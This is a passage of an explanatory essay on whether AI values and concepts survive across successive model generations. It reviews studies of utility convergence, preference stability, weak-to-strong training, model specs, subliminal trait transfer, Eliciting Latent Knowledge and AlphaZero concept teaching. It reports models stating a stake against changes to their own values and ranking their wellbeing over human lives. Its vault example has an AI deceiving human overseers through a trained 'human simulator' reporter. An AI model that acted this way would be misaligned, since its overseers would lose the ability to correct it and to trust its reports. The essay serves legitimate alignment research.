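Recovery is the ratio between a carried direction's effect and that of the receiving model's own direction, so it is meaningful only if the model's own direction works. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out the two smallest models as recipients in the science test, because their own directions barely helped or made things worse. They also left out another model in the test of declining requests, because it rarely declined anything. These exclusions were reasonable, but the same rule would probably have excluded a successor that had split or dropped a concept.

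The models in these studies were also trained on much the same human writing. The larger ones had learned more, but no one has shown that they categorize the world differently. So these experiments show how well researchers can find a concept in a model that already has it.

That is still useful for the inductive step, because a linear map found a working translation with little effort, even when one model was 70 times the size of the other. For some concepts, the carried direction was also hard to replace. Researchers could not build a working direction for the science questions inside the receiving model without labels, but the carried direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labeled questions.

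A developer that kept generation 0 running could also fit a map directly from it to generation 5. The developer would have to run both systems on the same texts and choose texts that cover the cases where the concept matters. For a much more capable successor, those include cases that nobody had thought of in generation 0's time.

### Whether models' preferences grow alike

Models' verdicts are easier to compare than their internal directions, because researchers can get verdicts by asking questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which outcome each model preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the order of the outcomes swapped and fitted a utility score to each outcome.

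Their model treats the utility of an outcome as slightly random, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If one outcome averages 1 and the other 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. A good fit means that the choices follow a consistent ranking. The fit improved with scale, and the largest models almost never preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

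More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across different developers. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that it comes from training on overlapping data. If it continues, each generation will tend to make much the same judgments as the last, but those judgments might be bad. The same study found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Later models could preserve such preferences.

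*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' choices lay from people's in the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Across 75 model configurations, the distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger is about a fifth closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation. The researchers also note that larger models may have become more consistent and predictable without adopting a shared system of values.

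Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models objected more to reversals of the preferences they held most strongly. These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not find that any model resisted modification. But a system that helps train its successor could act on such a preference, which would help its values survive whether or not people wanted them to.

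### How stable the measured preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues tested their results by rephrasing and translating the questions, but they always asked for a bare choice between two options. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same kind of choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video diary. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models.

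The ranking of 50 outcomes was broadly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also computed exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to a life. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

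The least stable categories included human life, animals and the AI's own survival, while war and other world events were more stable. The preferences of the most capable of the five models also depended most on the task. This weakens the argument from convergence, because two generations could agree closely on bare questions and disagree in the work people actually give them. Trhlik and colleagues leave open a milder explanation, that a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what the user expects the post to say, with its own preferences unchanged.

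Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned the claim that coherence grows with capability. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, it should also prefer an improved *A* to *B*. They wrote 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement containing increasing amounts of whatever makes it attractive. Models compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if its preference for the statement over the alternative never fell as the statement improved.

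| Model | Passed, answering at once | Passed, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most coherent, and reasoning made all three more coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Three related models are weak evidence of a trend, but the results show that a larger model does not always have steadier values than its smaller relatives. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones might make the small ones more coherent.

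Even consistent preferences may not matter much to what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting of utilities for seven models and predicted choices left out of the fit with 94.4 percent accuracy, but it argues that these preferences fail to act as incentives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that their largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility in over 60 percent of open-ended questions, which is compatible with both findings.

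None of these studies tests a change of concepts. Researchers write every outcome in everyday English, and a model can only choose between the options as written. Two models could both prefer saving a life but disagree about what counts as a life, and their answers would match unless a question involved a case they classify differently. Agreement between models on a list of outcomes is therefore evidence that the ranking carries over, but only weak evidence that the concepts being ranked do.

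### Weak teachers and strong students

Another way to carry verdicts forward is to train the new model on the old one's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small model learns a task and labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model then trains on those labels. If the larger model only imitates the labels, it will copy the mistakes, but it may instead learn the intended task and outperform the small model.

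Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent and the student would score 90 percent when trained on correct labels, a student that scores 81 percent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 70 percent of the gap. The formula has the same form as Armstrong and colleagues' recovery rate, with the weak teacher's score in place of the score without intervention.

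With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, but only when training included an extra term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers. Without that term, results were especially poor on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task nearest to values.

The setup has no real ontology shift, partly because the formula's denominator requires correct labels, which limits the tasks to ones whose answers people can already state in their own terms. GPT-4 had also read an enormous amount of human writing about these subjects, so the labels only had to indicate which of its existing concepts to use. Burns and colleagues recognized this disanalogy and noted that future systems may have abilities they did not learn from human writing.

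Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur's *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes the assumption explicit. In their theory, the student has fixed internal features and learns whichever permitted combination of them comes closest to the teacher's labels. With errors measured as average squared differences, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's disagreement with the teacher

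If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student is 0.10 away from the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 0.15, so its disagreement with the teacher guarantees an improvement. An overseer would want this guarantee for generation 2, which withholds a patient's records where generation 0 would have released them.

But the theorem assumes that the student's features can express the correct answer. If no combination of a successor's features equals the old concept of consent, its disagreement with generation 0 may be an improvement, a mistake or some of each, and the overseer can't tell which from the size of the disagreement. Weak-to-strong training thus supports the inductive step when the successor has the concept and only needs to learn which one is meant, but the theorem doesn't show that the successor has it.

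### Written principles

Developers also write down the values they want and train each generation of models to follow the document. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, notes that OpenAI aims its spec at the next three months or so and that Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. The essay argues that the behavior these documents describe will still persist into much more capable systems.

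One reason is that a company's spec represents an agreement among engineers, lawyers, executives and customers that nobody wants to renegotiate. The company has also built its training around the spec and has learned, over billions of conversations, where the current rules go wrong. Users get used to a model's habits, and programmers build software that relies on what it will and won't do. The public may also come to regard some behavior, such as impartiality toward the current government, as a standard and protest if a developer drops it.

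Forethought thinks force of habit could matter most if AI systems begin to improve one another very quickly. In its example, a system's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The people in charge are making urgent decisions all day, and matching each new system to the previous one's spec seems like the safe default. The final system, far more capable than any person, would then operate under rules written for a much less capable system.

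For the inductive argument, this means the wording would survive best just when the concepts behind it were changing fastest. Forethought's essay instead treats the survival of present rules as a problem. It finds very few traits that would be good at every level of capability, and names deep honesty and a lack of loyalty to small groups as plausible ones. It advises developers to prepare alternative specs and training data early so that they can switch.

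The essay presents an argument without measurements, and acknowledges this. It says that the strength of public expectations is undetermined and that users' habits protect only behavior they have already encountered. The case for inertia inside companies is the strongest, because any large organization changes slowly.

Forethought describes another kind of inertia that bypasses the document. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and the older models' traits can pass to the new ones through that text. In one version of this, called subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for an animal, writes sequences of numbers that seem unrelated to it, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the trait.

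*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) connects this to the directions that researchers carry between models. The experimenters extracted directions for ten traits from each of two variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one of them trained to reason at length. They then checked whether adding a direction made text written under the influence of a trait easier to predict. In one case, on ordinary text, a variant's own directions reduced the prediction error by 61.3 percent, and the other variant's directions reduced it by 57.3 percent. The effect was weaker on number sequences and absent between different families of models.

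Traits could therefore pass unnoticed between generations that share a base model, but a developer that starts with a new base would probably lose this channel. Forethought expects developers to be able to override specific, noticeable behaviors with new training data, but thinks broad attitudes may be much harder to change quickly. The channel both helps and hurts the inductive step, because it carries an older model's flaws as readily as its values.

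### Reading the same principle differently

Different models may interpret the same document differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They wrote a very large number of scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, and gave them to twelve models from four developers. The models' responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

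Differences between developers are expected, since their documents differ. The results for five OpenAI models, which the researchers judged against OpenAI's published spec, are more informative. Scenarios that produced more disagreement among these models also produced spec violations several times as often. When the researchers asked AI models to grade whether a response complied with the spec, the graders agreed with one another only moderately, even though they were all given the same text.

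The disagreement need not come from different concepts, because two readers who understand every word of a vague or contradictory spec alike may still choose differently. Arbital's definition of diamond had to specify whether carbon-14 counts, and a principle about harm leaves far more such cases open. The five models also don't form a clean line of successors, each more capable than the last and trained on an unchanged document. A closer test of the inductive step would hold the document fixed across several generations and add cases where an old concept and its likely replacement imply different answers, such as the sedated patient who signed.

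## Successors that use concepts their overseers lack

An overseer can include a sedated patient in a test only if it knows that sedation affects consent. A much more capable successor might affect patients in ways that neither the hospital's staff nor its older AI systems have concepts for, and then nobody would know which cases to test. The successor could presumably predict the effects of its own actions, so overseers could ask it about them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why the successor's answers would be hard to trust in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

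### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It relies on a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses the predictor to evaluate many sequences, then carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. People don't have to understand the actions, which are often too complicated to follow.

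A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake produces as good a video as one that stops the thief. But the predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the swap worked.

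Developers could therefore attach a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in English. They would train it on cases where people are sure what happened, such as clumsy thefts in plain view. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the room.
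- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two differ only when a theft would fool a person. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, training will favor the simulator, because it makes the same ones. (A strong model that learns from a weak teacher's labels can go wrong in the same way.)

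The hospital's developers could resolve a similar ambiguity, between signing a form and understanding it, by adding cases of sedated patients who had signed. But in the vault, people would mislabel the cases that would distinguish the two reporters. The direct translator is a version of de Blanc's map from new states to old ones. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that such a map exists for some concepts, but it does not imply that training will find that map when a simulator scores just as well.

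### Attempts to favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get training to produce the translator and found a possible failure in each. ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and describes a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. The table lists some ideas from both sources.

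| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who operated the vault supply the answers | The operator knows about tricks that a viewer would miss | It simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| Prefer simple reporters | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size |
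| Prefer reporters that compute little | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Reasoning like a person may be cheap in the training cases |
| Penalize sudden changes of answer | If thieves cover the camera faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the cover goes up between two frames | The predictor may encode similar situations very differently, so the translator's answers jump too |
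| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | True answers carry information about the vault | It hides information in answers that people cannot check |

The problem with simplicity matters most for successors, because the translator's disadvantage could grow with every more capable generation.

A more radical proposal is to change what people know. Software would search for the revision to people's model of the world that most improved their predictions, and people would adopt it, so that they knew what the predictor knows. But the best predictive model might have no concept of a diamond or a thief. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and be unable to say where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues could not describe a general method for recognizing the right correspondence between the old concepts and the new model, though they think people might still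 recognize it if they saw it.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubt that the mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours will look like a revolution in physics, with the AI reasoning in terms of vibrating strings. They worry more about messy cases, where a network does part of its reasoning in ways that nobody would recognize as abstractions. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such cases should be rare, at least for the concepts that matter most. ARC deliberately ignores how rare they are and rejects a training method as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another.

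In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution this strong exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. The problem appears to be still open in 2026. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page written a few years after the report, says researchers have no surefire way to recover what a model knows and people don't.

Other researchers have settled for methods that might work on the systems developers build. According to *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong experiments, has argued that methods for finding concepts without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. Without labels, these methods can't copy labelers' mistakes. However, a capable model also represents what people believe, so a label-free search could find "what a person would say" as easily as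 "what is true", and researchers would still have to work out which one it had found.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that AlphaZero's network still developed many human chess concepts. This is better evidence for shared concepts than agreement between models all trained on internet text, although humans and AlphaZero play with the same board and rules, which may explain some of the overlap.

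The overlap may not extend through a whole network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six human concepts, such as control of the center, in a different chess network. Their detectors were up to about 85 percent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent near the end. They take this as a sign of increasingly alien thinking. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so a concept that has already influenced the choice need not remain detectable there.

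Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each starting position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's activity, using as few of its units as possible, along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. The method did not require anyone to name the concept or label examples. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61 percent against the weaker.

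Each candidate concept then had to pass two filters, one of which tested whether the concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that exemplified the concept and picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

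The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, however many directions the researchers used. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

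Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

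Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is more than chance would usually produce, but by a narrower margin.

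The study had only four players, and each studied different concepts. It had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely because grandmasters look for unobvious ideas all the time.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square that the grandmaster had chosen straight away. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which justifies a later sacrifice of White's queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that looks terrible by the usual values of the pieces. The grandmaster called the concept's idea useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two. The researchers could not say exactly what the positions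 had in common for AlphaZero. People can apparently learn part of a concept from examples even when nobody can put it into words.

The earlier version of AlphaZero is at least as relevant to the inductive argument as the grandmasters are, because it is an older generation learning from a newer one. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. An AI overseer might therefore learn its successor's concepts with fairly little training, though the filter kept only concepts for which this kind of teaching worked.

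An overseer that learns its successor's new concept has gone through the same ontology shift. It can now follow the successor's judgments, but someone still has to show that those judgments agree with the old value. Chess avoids this problem because checkmate means the same thing to AlphaZero and to a beginner. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's queen sacrifices can play on and see who wins.

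### A result that was easy to check

In 2026, people could verify an AI system's mathematical result well before they understood it. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebraic geometry. He announced the result in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) recounts.

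The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another by formulas that add and multiply its coordinates. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that points very close together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map is locally invertible everywhere, it is invertible as a whole, so no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

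The counterexample is a map given by three explicit formulas in three variables. To check it, one calculates the Jacobian determinant, which is zero wherever local invertibility fails, and finds that it equals −2 everywhere. One then confirms that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had a computer check the map in the proof language Isabelle. Their entry is dated the same day as the announcement.

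None of this explains why the formulas work. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) writes that the example at first looks like a massive miracle. The determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to cancel out. Three polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients in total, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formulas.

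Other mathematicians had since found a geometric explanation, which Tao reworked into simpler terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three points to one place. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to either cannot mix up their roots, so the map is locally invertible. The remaining task was to find a suitable three-dimensional slice of this larger space, and the right slice turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

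Mathematicians did not need any of this to accept the result, because the conjecture used terms they already had and the check would have worked however alien the model's reasoning had been. Similarly, when Lorell used AI models to produce a proof about natural latents, people vetted the statement and left the computer to check the argument.

### Checking that no one is harmed

"No one is harmed" is also in the old vocabulary, but that doesn't make it easy to check a successor's plan against it without following the successor's reasoning. Logically, it is more like the Jacobian conjecture than the counterexample, because it is a claim about every case. One injured patient refutes it, and confirming an injury is often easy. Confirming that there are none means accounting for everyone the plan affects, including in ways nobody thought to look for.

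Mathematicians can confirm general statements because a proof covers every case at once and a computer can check each step. This requires a definition of every term that the computer can apply, and nobody has one for harm. An exact definition of harm would also have the same problem as Arbital's definition of diamond, which required prior knowledge of isotopes and relativity.

Narrower statements are much easier to check. A hospital can compare every dose with a limit and count infections and deaths. These measures catch many problems, and an overseer needs them. But a successor that plans with unfamiliar concepts could keep every measure in the normal range while hurting patients in a way that none of them covers. Waiting to see how patients fare doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

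The alternative is to understand the plan well enough to see whom it could hurt. The AlphaZero study gives some hope of this, but it also shows how far understanding can lag. After studying worked solutions, four of the world's strongest players matched AlphaZero on just under half of the new puzzles. They also had an answer key, and the nearest equivalent for harm is the judgment of the same people who need help understanding the plan.

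If people can neither check the outcome nor follow the plan, they have to rely on the successor's report. Whether the value survives then depends on whether that report comes from a translator or a simulator. Christiano and colleagues sensibly ask only that a system answer truthfully when the question is plain and the case isn't borderline, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They hope this would be enough for AI systems to keep people safe, keep their options open, and leave harder questions to people in the future. This approach needs only the coarse, clear parts of concepts like person and harm, which the theorems suggest are the most likely to carry over.

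It does assume that questions with clear answers today will still have them while a much more capable system changes the world. For example, "Is this patient alive?" usually had a clear answer until ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped functioning.
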